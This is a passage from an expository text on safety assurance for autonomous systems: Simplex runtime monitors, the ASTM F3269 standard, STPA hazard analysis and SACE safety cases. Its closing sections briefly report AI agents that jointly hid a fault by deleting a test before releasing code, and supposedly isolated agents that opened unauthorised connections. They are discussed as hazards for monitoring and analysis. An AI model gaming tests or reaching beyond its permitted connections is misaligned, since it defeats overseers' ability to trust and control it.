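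Designers disagree about which parts need proof. According to the survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly in advance. Another makes no assumptions about the backup. An onboard computer calculates where the backup's commands would lead and stores the latest path it has found safe, so the system can always return to that path. This leaves less to prove about the backup, but the calculation must be fast enough and needs an accurate model of the system.

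### When the monitor has to switch

A monitor that waits until something is wrong will often switch to the backup too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all safety constraints, from recoverable states, where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. A robot rolling at 2 m/s towards a wall 10 cm away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because no brake can stop the robot in time.

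*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the exact condition. Let x be the current state, u the proposed command, η the time until the next check, U the set of unsafe states and R the set of recoverable states. The monitor must switch to the backup if

Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

The first term covers every state the system could pass through before the next check, and the second covers every state it could be in at that check. The complex controller may therefore stay in control only if the system can't become unsafe before the next check and is certain to be recoverable at that point.

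A system that follows this rule and starts in a recoverable state stays safe. At each check, either the complex controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the backup takes over and keeps the state recoverable. The proof uses no facts about how the complex controller works, but it requires the monitor and the backup to run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. It also requires the predictions to include everything that could happen before the next check, such as a gust of wind or a person's next step.

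The hard part is finding the states from which the backup can recover. Designers often shrink their estimate of this region by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step, and the monitor switches to the backup when the system leaves the smaller region. If they underestimate the recoverable region, the backup takes over more often than necessary, and if they overestimate it, the guarantee fails. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule can be only as good as the description of the recoverable region.

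The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control from the backup to the main controller. If it returned control as soon as the danger passed, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, returns control only when the robot is in a stricter set of "safer" states. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the backup has to stay in charge for a minimum time so that it can stabilise the robot first.

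### A robot that approaches an obstacle

Suppose a robot drives towards a fixed obstacle at speed v and its backup can brake at a constant deceleration a. If t is the delay before the brakes take hold, the monitor must hand over while the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d > v·t + v²/(2a)

The delay includes the wait for the next check. If the monitor checks every 100 ms and takes 50 ms to calculate, and the brakes take another 100 ms, t is 250 ms. A robot moving at its top speed of 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² covers 0.5 m during the delay and 1 m while braking, so the limit is 1.5 m. At lower speeds, the monitor would also have to allow for the complex controller speeding up during the delay. A robot with a top speed of 4 m/s and the same delay and braking would need 5 m.

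The designers add a 0.3 m margin and set the handover at a measured distance of 1.8 m. An error in the measurement then directly reduces the margin.

| Measured distance too long by | True distance at handover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.8 m | The robot stops 0.3 m short |
| 0.2 m | 1.6 m | It stops 0.1 m short |
| 0.3 m | 1.5 m | It stops as it touches the obstacle |
| 0.4 m | 1.4 m | It hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s |

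Other errors use up the same margin. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 1.75 m to stop, which still leaves 5 cm to the obstacle. If the measured distance is also 0.2 m too long, the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s, although either problem alone would have been harmless. No margin is large enough if the sensor misses the obstacle completely.

### What the requirement now depends on

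The requirement that the robot not hit a fixed obstacle now depends on the distance sensor, the monitor, the switch, the backup, the brakes, and the processor and power supply that support them. It no longer depends on the route-planning software, however large, as long as partitioning keeps that software from interfering with the monitor.

This can greatly reduce the testing needed for statistical evidence. Suppose the complex controller drives at an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the protection fails on one such occasion in 10,000. The robot then has one collision in 10 million hours. Engineers would need about 30 million hours without a collision to support that figure by testing the whole system. They would need about 3,000 hours of driving without an error and 30,000 staged approaches without a failure to support the two separate figures, each with 95 per cent confidence. At one approach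 a minute, the second test would take three weeks. But the staged approaches must resemble the real ones. If the complex controller mostly fails at glass doors, and the distance sensor also misses glass, the protection will fail far more often than the test indicates.

The results of the 30,000 approaches also remain valid after developers retrain the complex controller, unless the new version brings the robot into different kinds of danger.

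### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a standard for aircraft, with the number F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the term "complex function" for anything that its builders did not develop to accepted aviation standards, including machine learning and off-the-shelf software. It adds an input manager to the parts of Simplex, which checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use them. Designers have to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They also have to work out the system's coverage, which is

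(states where a monitor works) ∩ (states where a backup works)

For example, if a drone's monitor needs satellite navigation and its backup can hold position only in winds below 12 m/s, the coverage excludes both a calm street without a satellite signal and an open field in a storm. Designers must keep the aircraft within the coverage because the standard's guarantees do not apply outside it.

The standard's main example is a system on the US Air Force's F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, performs a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the unverified complex function in this case. The example shows that runtime assurance can work in service, but this hazard is unusually easy to monitor because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance.

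The earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, may also apply to aspects of manned aircraft and to ground systems. The new edition is meant to let developers upgrade a complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose employers include Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the reasoning behind the revision.

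Following F3269 doesn't by itself get an aircraft certified. When the committee wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. ASTM (2025) has begun revising a guide to the committee's drone standards. The revised guide is meant to help manufacturers use those standards to comply with proposed FAA rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, but the announcement doesn't mention F3269. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran until September 2024, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

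### When the monitor needs the perception that it guards

The monitor in the robot example needed only a distance. A driverless car's monitor has to determine whether anything is in the car's path. If it relies on the planner's learned detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor will wrongly treat the road as clear, even if its own calculations are correct. This is the most serious objection to runtime assurance for driving, because perception is the component engineers find hardest to specify. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the learned component.

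In Cofer's example, an aircraft steers along a runway or taxiway, and a learned component uses camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance without machine learning, using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and the aircraft's measured accelerations. To provoke errors, the team trained the learned component only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened. This works because the runway's position is fixed and recorded in a database, unlike a pedestrian's position, which has to come from perception.

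Perception Simplex, an earlier design by a group that included Sha, gives the monitor an obstacle detector of its own. A laser scanner measures the surroundings, and a conventional algorithm groups nearby points into objects. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m, for example, it is certain to detect a 50 cm obstacle within 20 m. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from about 46 km/h, which is then its highest safe speed. If the scanner takes only two readings a second, the obstacle may wait another half second for a reading, and the limit drops to about 39 km/h.

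This answers much of the objection but has drawbacks. The detector detects objects without identifying them, so it responds the same way to a cardboard box and a child. It also treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path, and its only response is to stop the car completely.

### Synergistic Simplex

In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues try to make Perception Simplex less cautious without weakening its guarantee. They let the learned software and the verified safety layer exchange information in both directions.

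When the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends it the constraint that the action breaks, such as the position of an obstacle, and asks for a new proposal. If the new proposal also fails the check, the safety layer brakes as a backup. This design is easy to prove safe because every action that reaches the car has either passed the check or is the backup braking.

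The safety layer uses the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on unverified data. Bansal and colleagues allow it here if no data flow between the function that estimates the lanes and the learned obstacle detector. They forbid the safety layer from using anything that feeds the detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer.

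They tested the lane link in the driving simulator CARLA, in 60 daylight runs with clear weather and no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design drove ten times with the obstacle in its own lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
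|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The learned model in these runs couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested the other link in a second simulator, nuPlan. The car got past an obstacle in its own lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links together.

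The experiments are good evidence that lane information prevents needless stops. They provide little evidence of safety, since ten runs without a collision suggest only that the collision rate is below about 26 per cent. The safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. The researchers say the guarantee still holds if an obstacle moves away from the car, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks across the road.

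The definition of independence is also weaker than the word suggests. It rules out data flow between lane detection and obstacle detection, but allows both to draw on a common source. Bansal and colleagues note that the two use the same sensor inputs, so low sun could make both fail at once. Their formulas show the possible effect. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault by itself leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

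| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both functions fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

The paper calls the extra risk marginal, which is true only if f₂f₃ is small. It argues that double faults lie outside the guarantees of both designs, and that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. But if such a car has an obstacle straight ahead, Perception Simplex brakes, while Synergistic Simplex may place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. Synergistic Simplex therefore keeps the separate obstacle detector, which is the important part of the answer to the objection, but again relies on some shared perception in order to stop less often.

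### When the backup has no safe option

The guarantee holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state, and other people's actions can make that state unrecoverable. A car at 36 km/h that needs 13 m to stop can't brake in time to avoid a pedestrian who steps out 5 m ahead. To prevent this, the monitor would have to assume that anyone on the pavement might step out, and limit the car to about 20 km/h whenever someone was that close.

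Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Designers can give the backup more options, such as driving to the hard shoulder, but it then has to perceive the traffic beside and behind the vehicle and plan a path. Each added capability makes the backup harder to verify.

Unnecessary braking is also a hazard, and even rare false alarms can cause it often. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million. That causes one unnecessary stop in about 28 hours of driving, or 36 an hour in a fleet of 1,000 cars. A larger margin for measurement errors makes such stops more frequent. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching. Cofer's design includes an intermediate command that slows the aircraft without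 halting it. This shortens the stopping distance and gives the learned component time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

Monitoring also can't guarantee that something good will eventually happen. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 with plenty of fuel on board. Two computers controlled the pumps between the tanks, and both had known faults. The one that the system selected as healthier gave correct commands but couldn't send them to the pumps. No backup took over, because the computers reported that they had not both failed. Rushby's remedy is to add a deadline, since a monitor can check a requirement such as "the pumps should run at least once an hour". This requirement also concerns the fuel supply directly. Monitoring the computers against their own detailed requirements would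 have missed the problem, because the fault was in those requirements.

### Harm spread over several agents

If each of the two robots that blocked the fire exit had its own monitor, both robots would pass every check. Each keeps its distance and stands still, which is what most backups would have made it do. ASTM allows several runtime assurance systems to work side by side if they don't compete to control the same output. The robots meet this condition because each controls only its own motors, but together they still block the exit.

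Stopping a robot can even harm the others. In Bjerknes and Winfield's trials, the most harmful fault was a robot that couldn't move but still signalled to its neighbours. A monitor that halts one robot in such a swarm creates much the same situation.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines monitors with contracts. Each component has its own backup and a switching rule derived from its contract, so the contracts hold even if the complex controllers behave incorrectly. The system therefore satisfies every property that the contracts together imply. This would work well for a rule that bars all robots from the exit area, but it doesn't help with a requirement that no practical set of contracts implies, such as the limit on how many robots in a swarm may be stationary.

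For those requirements, designers need a monitor of the whole group. It must receive every robot's position in time, and its backup must be able to clear the exit while the robots are in each other's way, which is much harder than stopping them. Groups of AI agents pose the same problem. When the three agents together hid a fault by removing a test, a separate monitor on each agent would have found only permitted actions. A monitor of the shared code could block any release that follows the removal of a test, but only if someone has identified this hazard beforehand.

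## Hazard analysis and safety cases for systems with emergent behaviour

A runtime monitor protects only against hazards that someone has identified in advance, and engineers use hazard analysis to identify them. Before a system enters service, its developers also have to argue in a safety case that it is safe enough, even if evidence about its components doesn't establish this. Emergent behaviour makes both tasks harder, because a system can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken.

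### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards safety as an emergent property that comes from the way components interact. Engineers therefore have to make each component reliable and also keep the interactions within limits, which she calls constraints. Her hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), applies this view. The *STPA Handbook* explains that the method accounts for accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed.

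DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, similarly argues in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that safety is not a property of components, and that engineers can't determine it by studying components outside the system. DNV criticises the practice of using component reliability as a proxy for system safety.

Leveson is right that a component such as a hydraulic unit is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, but this doesn't settle how much component tests can show. A car's stopping distance also comes from interaction, yet component tests and a simple sum were enough to prove that the car stops within 13 m on a road with enough grip. Leveson uses "emergent" to mean roughly that a property belongs to the whole, which is a much easier condition to meet than weak emergence. Her view is a good reason to start the analysis from the whole system, but engineers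 still have to find out, for each requirement, whether component evidence is enough.

### STPA on a blocked exit

The incident in which two cloakroom robots blocked a fire exit provides a short illustration of STPA's four steps. Suppose a supervisor watches the robots on a map and can order them to clear the exit.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would rule the hazards out. Here the loss is that people can't escape a fire. The hazard is an exit without a gap of at least 80 cm, and the constraint is that the exit must always have such a gap.

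The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Each robot's controller sends drive and stop commands to its motors and receives distance readings. The supervisor sends orders to the robots and sees their positions on the map, which refreshes every five seconds.

Analysts then search for unsafe control actions by asking, for each command, when it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

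| When is it dangerous? | A robot's command to stop | The supervisor's order to clear the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A person is in the robot's way | Robots are blocking the exit |
| Given | The robot is in the exit and another robot is standing there | People are already walking where the robots will drive |
| Too early or too late | The robot stops after it has entered the exit | A crowd has already reached the exit |
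| Ended too soon or kept up too long | Two robots keep waiting for each other | The order ends when only one robot has left |

The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The robots' program is based on the assumption that a nearby robot will soon drive on. That assumption is false when the other robot is waiting too, even though the sensors and motors of both work perfectly. The supervisor may not step in because the map shows each robot as a dot, which hides the width of the gaps.

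These scenarios lead to new requirements. For instance, the map must show how much of the exit is free. The table also shows that two requirements can conflict, because a robot in the exit must stop for a person but must not stop beside another robot. It can't always do both, which is a good reason to keep robots out of the exit altogether.

An analysis that starts from component failures would probably miss the blockage, because it would have no entry for two working robots that wait for each other. Its entry for "motor failure in the exit" would record that one stranded robot leaves 87.5 cm on each side, which is enough for people to get out.

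The method can produce a lot of material. Becker and colleagues identified their hundreds of causes by asking much the same questions about the commands in their car brake.

### What STPA leaves open

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. The table shows that two robots can block the exit, but not whether this will happen every hour or every ten years. Engineers have to run or simulate the swarm to estimate that. They need such an estimate to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable or which of two designs is safer.

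The result also depends on the analysts' imagination, because they will write "another robot is standing there" in the table only if they think of the other robot. Leveson says STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development that engineers previously found only in operation. It can probably find some of them, but analysts can't know how many it misses.

In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat, who are interested in fleets of autonomous machines, also object that STPA is essentially suited to static, single systems. They think it can't deal with emergent behaviour in a system made up of other systems. The fire exit example suggests why this could be a problem. It takes two robots to block the exit, but a control diagram may well have only one box for "robot". Analysts can add a second robot once they suspect a problem between two, but 50 robots form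 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the groups change as the robots move. Because the robots are identical, analysts can treat many of these groups alike, but not those in which position and timing matter.

### The structure of the safety case

The safety case for a car brake can follow the breakdown of the requirement. Its top claim is that the car stops within 13 m. Claims about each component's delay and about the deceleration support it, each with a test report as evidence. The argument also needs the claim, easily left out, that these lower claims together imply the top one. For the brake, a sum is enough to prove that claim.

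There is no such sum for a limit on how many robots in a swarm may be stationary, so the claim has to be about the swarm as a whole and rest on evidence about the whole swarm. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a pattern that allows this. SACE is the eight-phase process that McDermid and colleagues describe, and version 1.1 came out in July 2026.

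The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers first divide this claim into operation inside and outside the conditions for which they designed the system. For operation inside those conditions, they argue that the system is safe in each hazardous scenario they have identified. They go through the design level by level only after this.

At each level, developers must support every safety requirement with direct evidence, requirements at the next level down, or both. They can therefore stop breaking down one requirement at a higher level than another. In the cloakroom, they can support the limit on stationary robots with trials of the whole swarm, while they break the weight limit down to the level of the individual robot.

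Hawkins and colleagues want top-level requirements to describe behaviour visible from outside the system. In their example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the car in front suddenly brakes. They advise against writing this as a requirement on the brakes, because brake requirements should come later, from the design. A team that started with the brakes might overlook that the planner can also bring the car dangerously close to the one in front.

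SACE also requires developers to justify each step from one level of requirements down to the next, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this can be harder for autonomous systems because the gaps in meaning between levels are sometimes large. For example, developers might have to justify translating "do not endanger pedestrians" into "find 95 per cent of the pedestrians in these images".

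A system may also meet all its requirements and still do something else that is dangerous. SACE therefore has a separate phase in which developers examine the design at each level for such behaviour. If they then change the design, they have to examine it again, because the change may introduce new hazards. This is probably the most important phase for emergent behaviour, since it doesn't rely on the requirements being complete.

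### Dangerous decisions by working machines

Hawkins and colleagues find hazardous scenarios by comparing the real situation with the system's information about it and considering each action the system could take. Their example is a robot on a planned path.

| Is an object in the path? | Does the robot detect one? | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
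| Yes | Yes | Continues more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Goes round the object | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

In the fourth row, the robot has detected the object and stopped. Analysts still have to ask what the stationary robot might obstruct, even though stopping looks cautious. In the cloakroom, it might obstruct the fire exit. The table describes only one robot's decision, so analysts have to combine two such rows to discover that both robots may stop there at once.

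For components, Hawkins and colleagues adapt a traditional method in which analysts apply guide words such as "more" and "less" to each function. They suggest that autonomous systems may need additional words, two of which fit problems at the pedestrian crossing. "Intermittent" would prompt engineers to ask what happens if the detector misses every fourth image, the fault that kept the tracker from ever reporting the pedestrian. "Erroneous but credible" covers an out-of-date distance that passes a range check.

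### When the list of scenarios is incomplete

A safety argument organised by scenario also suits a car with an end-to-end model, which has few separate components to make claims about. Developers can instead make separate claims about the car's safety at crossings, at roundabouts and on motorways. The main doubt is then whether the list of scenarios is complete, rather than whether the claims about components together show that the car is safe.

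Even a small gap in the list can matter. Suppose the listed scenarios make up 99.9 per cent of driving time, and in them the car has one serious failure in 10 million hours. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, which nobody has analysed, it has one in 1,000 hours. The unlisted scenarios then cause one serious failure in every million hours of driving, about ten times as many as the listed ones.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can specify every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. They ask developers to describe the operating conditions in enough detail to show important differences. A description of an office that mentions only "doors", for example, doesn't distinguish glass doors, which some sensors can't detect. But too much detail makes the analysis impossible. Ten features with five possible values each already give almost 10 million combinations.

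Developers also need a plan for conditions the description doesn't cover and for failures under the described conditions. One option is to restrict operation. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can drive slowly to a safe place, and a crowded swarm could send half its robots to park.

A system can also hand control to a person, but this creates hazards of its own. The person may be out of practice, or may find the system's actions hard to understand and override it when it is behaving safely. It may also be unclear who is in charge. These are unsafe interactions of the kind Leveson describes, because they can occur without either the person or the machine failing.

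SACE has two limits that matter for emergent behaviour. It covers how an autonomous system interacts with others, but it doesn't explicitly cover the added problems of assuring the safety of several systems that work together. Developers of a swarm would have to extend it or use a proposal made for swarms, such as AERoS. It also covers only the work done before a system enters service, but a swarm may behave differently if its owner later adds robots. Hawkins and colleagues recommend monitoring trends during operation. If the share of stationary robots rose from 2 to 8 per cent in a month, the swarm would still be under its 10 per cent limit, but engineers would have a warning.

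### Recording doubts in the argument

Developers who want approval have an incentive to collect evidence in favour of their system. SACE partly counters this by marking the points in an argument where developers must give separate reasons for confidence, for example confidence that they have found all the important hazards. It also requires an independent person to review the design, who may have to come from another organisation if the risk is high.

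Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the argument. A "defeater" is a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to a claim, might be wrong. Developers have to refute it, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. They also have to state and justify separately that a group of lower claims implies the claim above it, so a critic who doubts that claims about the components establish a claim about the whole system knows exactly which claim to challenge.

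Suppose developers claim, based on simulation and trials with five robots, that fewer than 10 per cent of 50 cloakroom robots will ever be stationary at once. Their list of doubts might begin like this.

| Doubt | Possible answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator may underestimate crowding | Repeat the most crowded runs with real robots | Conditions that the runs leave out |
| Fifty robots may behave differently from five | Add a few robots at a time and measure after each step | Rare events that a short trial would miss |
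| An update may change how robots avoid each other | Repeat the trials after every such update | Small changes that the trials can't detect |
| Visitors may block robots on purpose | Limit the claim to visitors who don't | A risk that the operator has to accept |

The first doubt is justified because the detailed simulator in the cloakroom trials greatly underestimated crowding near the exit. Without the table, a reader of the safety case might see only that the simulated swarm had met its limit.

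The table may still omit important doubts, either because nobody thought of them or because the team filled it with weak objections and answered those instead. But a written doubt is harder to forget when the system changes. If the operator later wants 80 robots, the second row shows which evidence no longer applies.

### Objectives and guidance from practitioners

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) lists what developers should achieve and leaves the choice of methods largely to them. Its objectives for single computations, such as route planning, mostly concern preventing faults. Those for the architecture concern tolerating faults, for example by checking whether a planned route makes sense. Those for the platform (the finished machine) concern what it should do and how it should affect its surroundings.

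The platform objectives are the most relevant to emergent behaviour. One requires developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the platform, and others cover people, the environment and the things the platform interacts with. But a platform is typically a single vehicle, not a swarm, so the objectives have the same limit as SACE. In 2022 the Club also said that the objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, and that it did not yet consider them "proven through use".

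The Safety Critical Systems Club's later guidance, *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025) and *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)* (2026), starts from the premise that traditional tools can't adequately analyse today's complex systems, partly because of their emergent behaviour. Both versions describe tools to replace or supplement the traditional ones from design to the end of a system's life. The group that wrote them says on its page, *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)*, that current practice does not assess or manage emergent behaviour sufficiently. It was discussing a draft of version 2.3 in June 2026.

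Both editions define emergent behaviour as behaviour that people can't explain by examining the individual components. If this means examining one robot at a time, the definition covers the blocked exit. If it means that even all the robots' rules together can't explain the behaviour, the definition excludes the blocked exit and most of the other hazards that engineers worry about. The first reading is more useful because it includes hazards that no test of a single component would reveal, even if they are easy to explain afterwards.

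### Does hazard analysis scale?

McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems. Engineers still have to look for single points of failure, for example, and eliminate them or limit their effects. But the existing methods need to be supplemented with further analyses. One looks for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings that could lead to dangerous decisions. Another looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The second is especially relevant to emergent behaviour, since the two robots at the fire exit had detected each other correctly.

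Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, are much less hopeful about traditional methods. They argue that risk analysis assumes engineers can list the causes of danger at the design stage and build in a way to detect, contain and recover from each one. They cite a study that found 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. If any of these can occur together, there are 15,400 possible pairs and 893,200 groups of three. They think the traditional approach can work for mechanical and electrical failures, but consider these only a small part of the risk. Their objection extends beyond older methods, since they include STPA among the techniques that are hard to apply.

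Sifakis and Harel give the example of an emergent hazard in which four cars at a junction strictly follow the right-of-way rule and end up all waiting for each other. They call this deadlock trivial, but consider such situations generally difficult to find and prevent at the design stage. They therefore favour runtime assurance for hazards that are hard to predict, and they see simulation and testing as the only feasible way to validate a whole system.

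These alternatives still require hazard analysis. Someone has to decide which states a monitor should prevent, which Hawkins and colleagues consider one of the biggest challenges in runtime monitoring. Someone also has to choose the scenarios for simulation. Sifakis and Harel themselves reject the argument that a low risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because some miles are more revealing than others. A mile past a busy school, for example, tests a car more than a mile on an empty motorway. They want tests that cover all relevant situations, but they admit that it isn't clear how to measure coverage. The main reason is that nobody has a complete definition of the requirements and possible scenarios, and much the same gap makes risk analysis difficult.

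They do suggest ways to narrow it, such as grouping situations that should lead to the same result, like three cars in a row in one lane, and testing one from each group. If 10,000 scenes fell into 50 groups, 50 tests would cover them all, provided the scenes in each group were equivalent for the car. That is hard to guarantee with a learned model, because a shadow or an unusual colour may change what it does.

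Sifakis and Harel also conclude that mathematically proving a whole autonomous system's properties isn't feasible. Their reason is that some questions about systems with a variable number of parts have no general method of solution. Their conclusion is too strong, because a particular system can still be easy to analyse. For example, if every robot stays out of the exit area, the exit is clear of robots however many there are.

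DNV's *reductionism vs systems approach* argues that studying the parts is enough for simple systems that engineers can take apart, while complex systems need a systems approach. In this approach, engineers describe each level of the system by its composition, environment, structure and mechanisms, and analyse the emergent behaviour at each level. The description can show them where to look, but they still have to simulate or test the system to find out what happens there. It may be better to choose the approach separately for each requirement, since a single swarm can have some requirements that engineers can check by studying the parts and others that need a systems approach.

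The disagreement is about how much a safety argument made before a system enters service can establish. Hawkins and colleagues agree with Sifakis and Harel that a city street presents too many possible situations to list, and both groups recommend simulation and runtime monitors. But Hawkins and colleagues, like McDermid and colleagues, expect developers to make the argument strong enough by restricting where the system operates, justifying their list of scenarios and preparing for surprises. Sifakis and Harel expect less from design-stage analysis and rely more on protection during operation. Accident records are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon, because serious accidents are rare and the systems differ in many ways besides their approach to safety.

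### How safe a driverless car has to be

A safety case also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE leaves to other guidance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a consultation in which the UK Law Commission offered the public three standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Parliament later chose a standard close to the first in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

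An overall average can hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose human drivers on some roads kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and driverless cars would kill 10 occupants and 40 cyclists. Total deaths would halve, but twice as many cyclists would die. Hawkins and colleagues therefore see some attraction in judging a car by its performance in specific scenarios. They also note that passengers and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build the car judge whether that risk is acceptable. They want developers to document and communicate the basis for this judgement.

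A standard for a single car would leave out effects that arise between cars, such as braking that gets harder from each car to the next in a line of traffic. To cover them, the safety case would need a claim about the traffic as well as the vehicle, but a single manufacturer controls only part of the traffic.

### Safety cases for AI agents

Researchers have begun to use these methods on software-only AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for advanced AI, and found that the method can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss.

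In the example of the three agents that together released a faulty program, an analyst could ask when the release command would be dangerous. One answer is "after an agent has removed a test that revealed a real fault". The corresponding constraint is that nobody may release the program until someone has found out why the test failed. The analyst can identify this hazard without assuming that any agent malfunctions.

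Baumgart and Punnekkat's objection to STPA is more serious for agents than for robots. The control structure of a car brake stays as engineers built it, but agents can open connections that are missing from the diagram, as the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents did in July 2026. A safety case for a group of agents would therefore need a claim that they have no connections beyond those in the diagram, and evidence that someone has searched for them.
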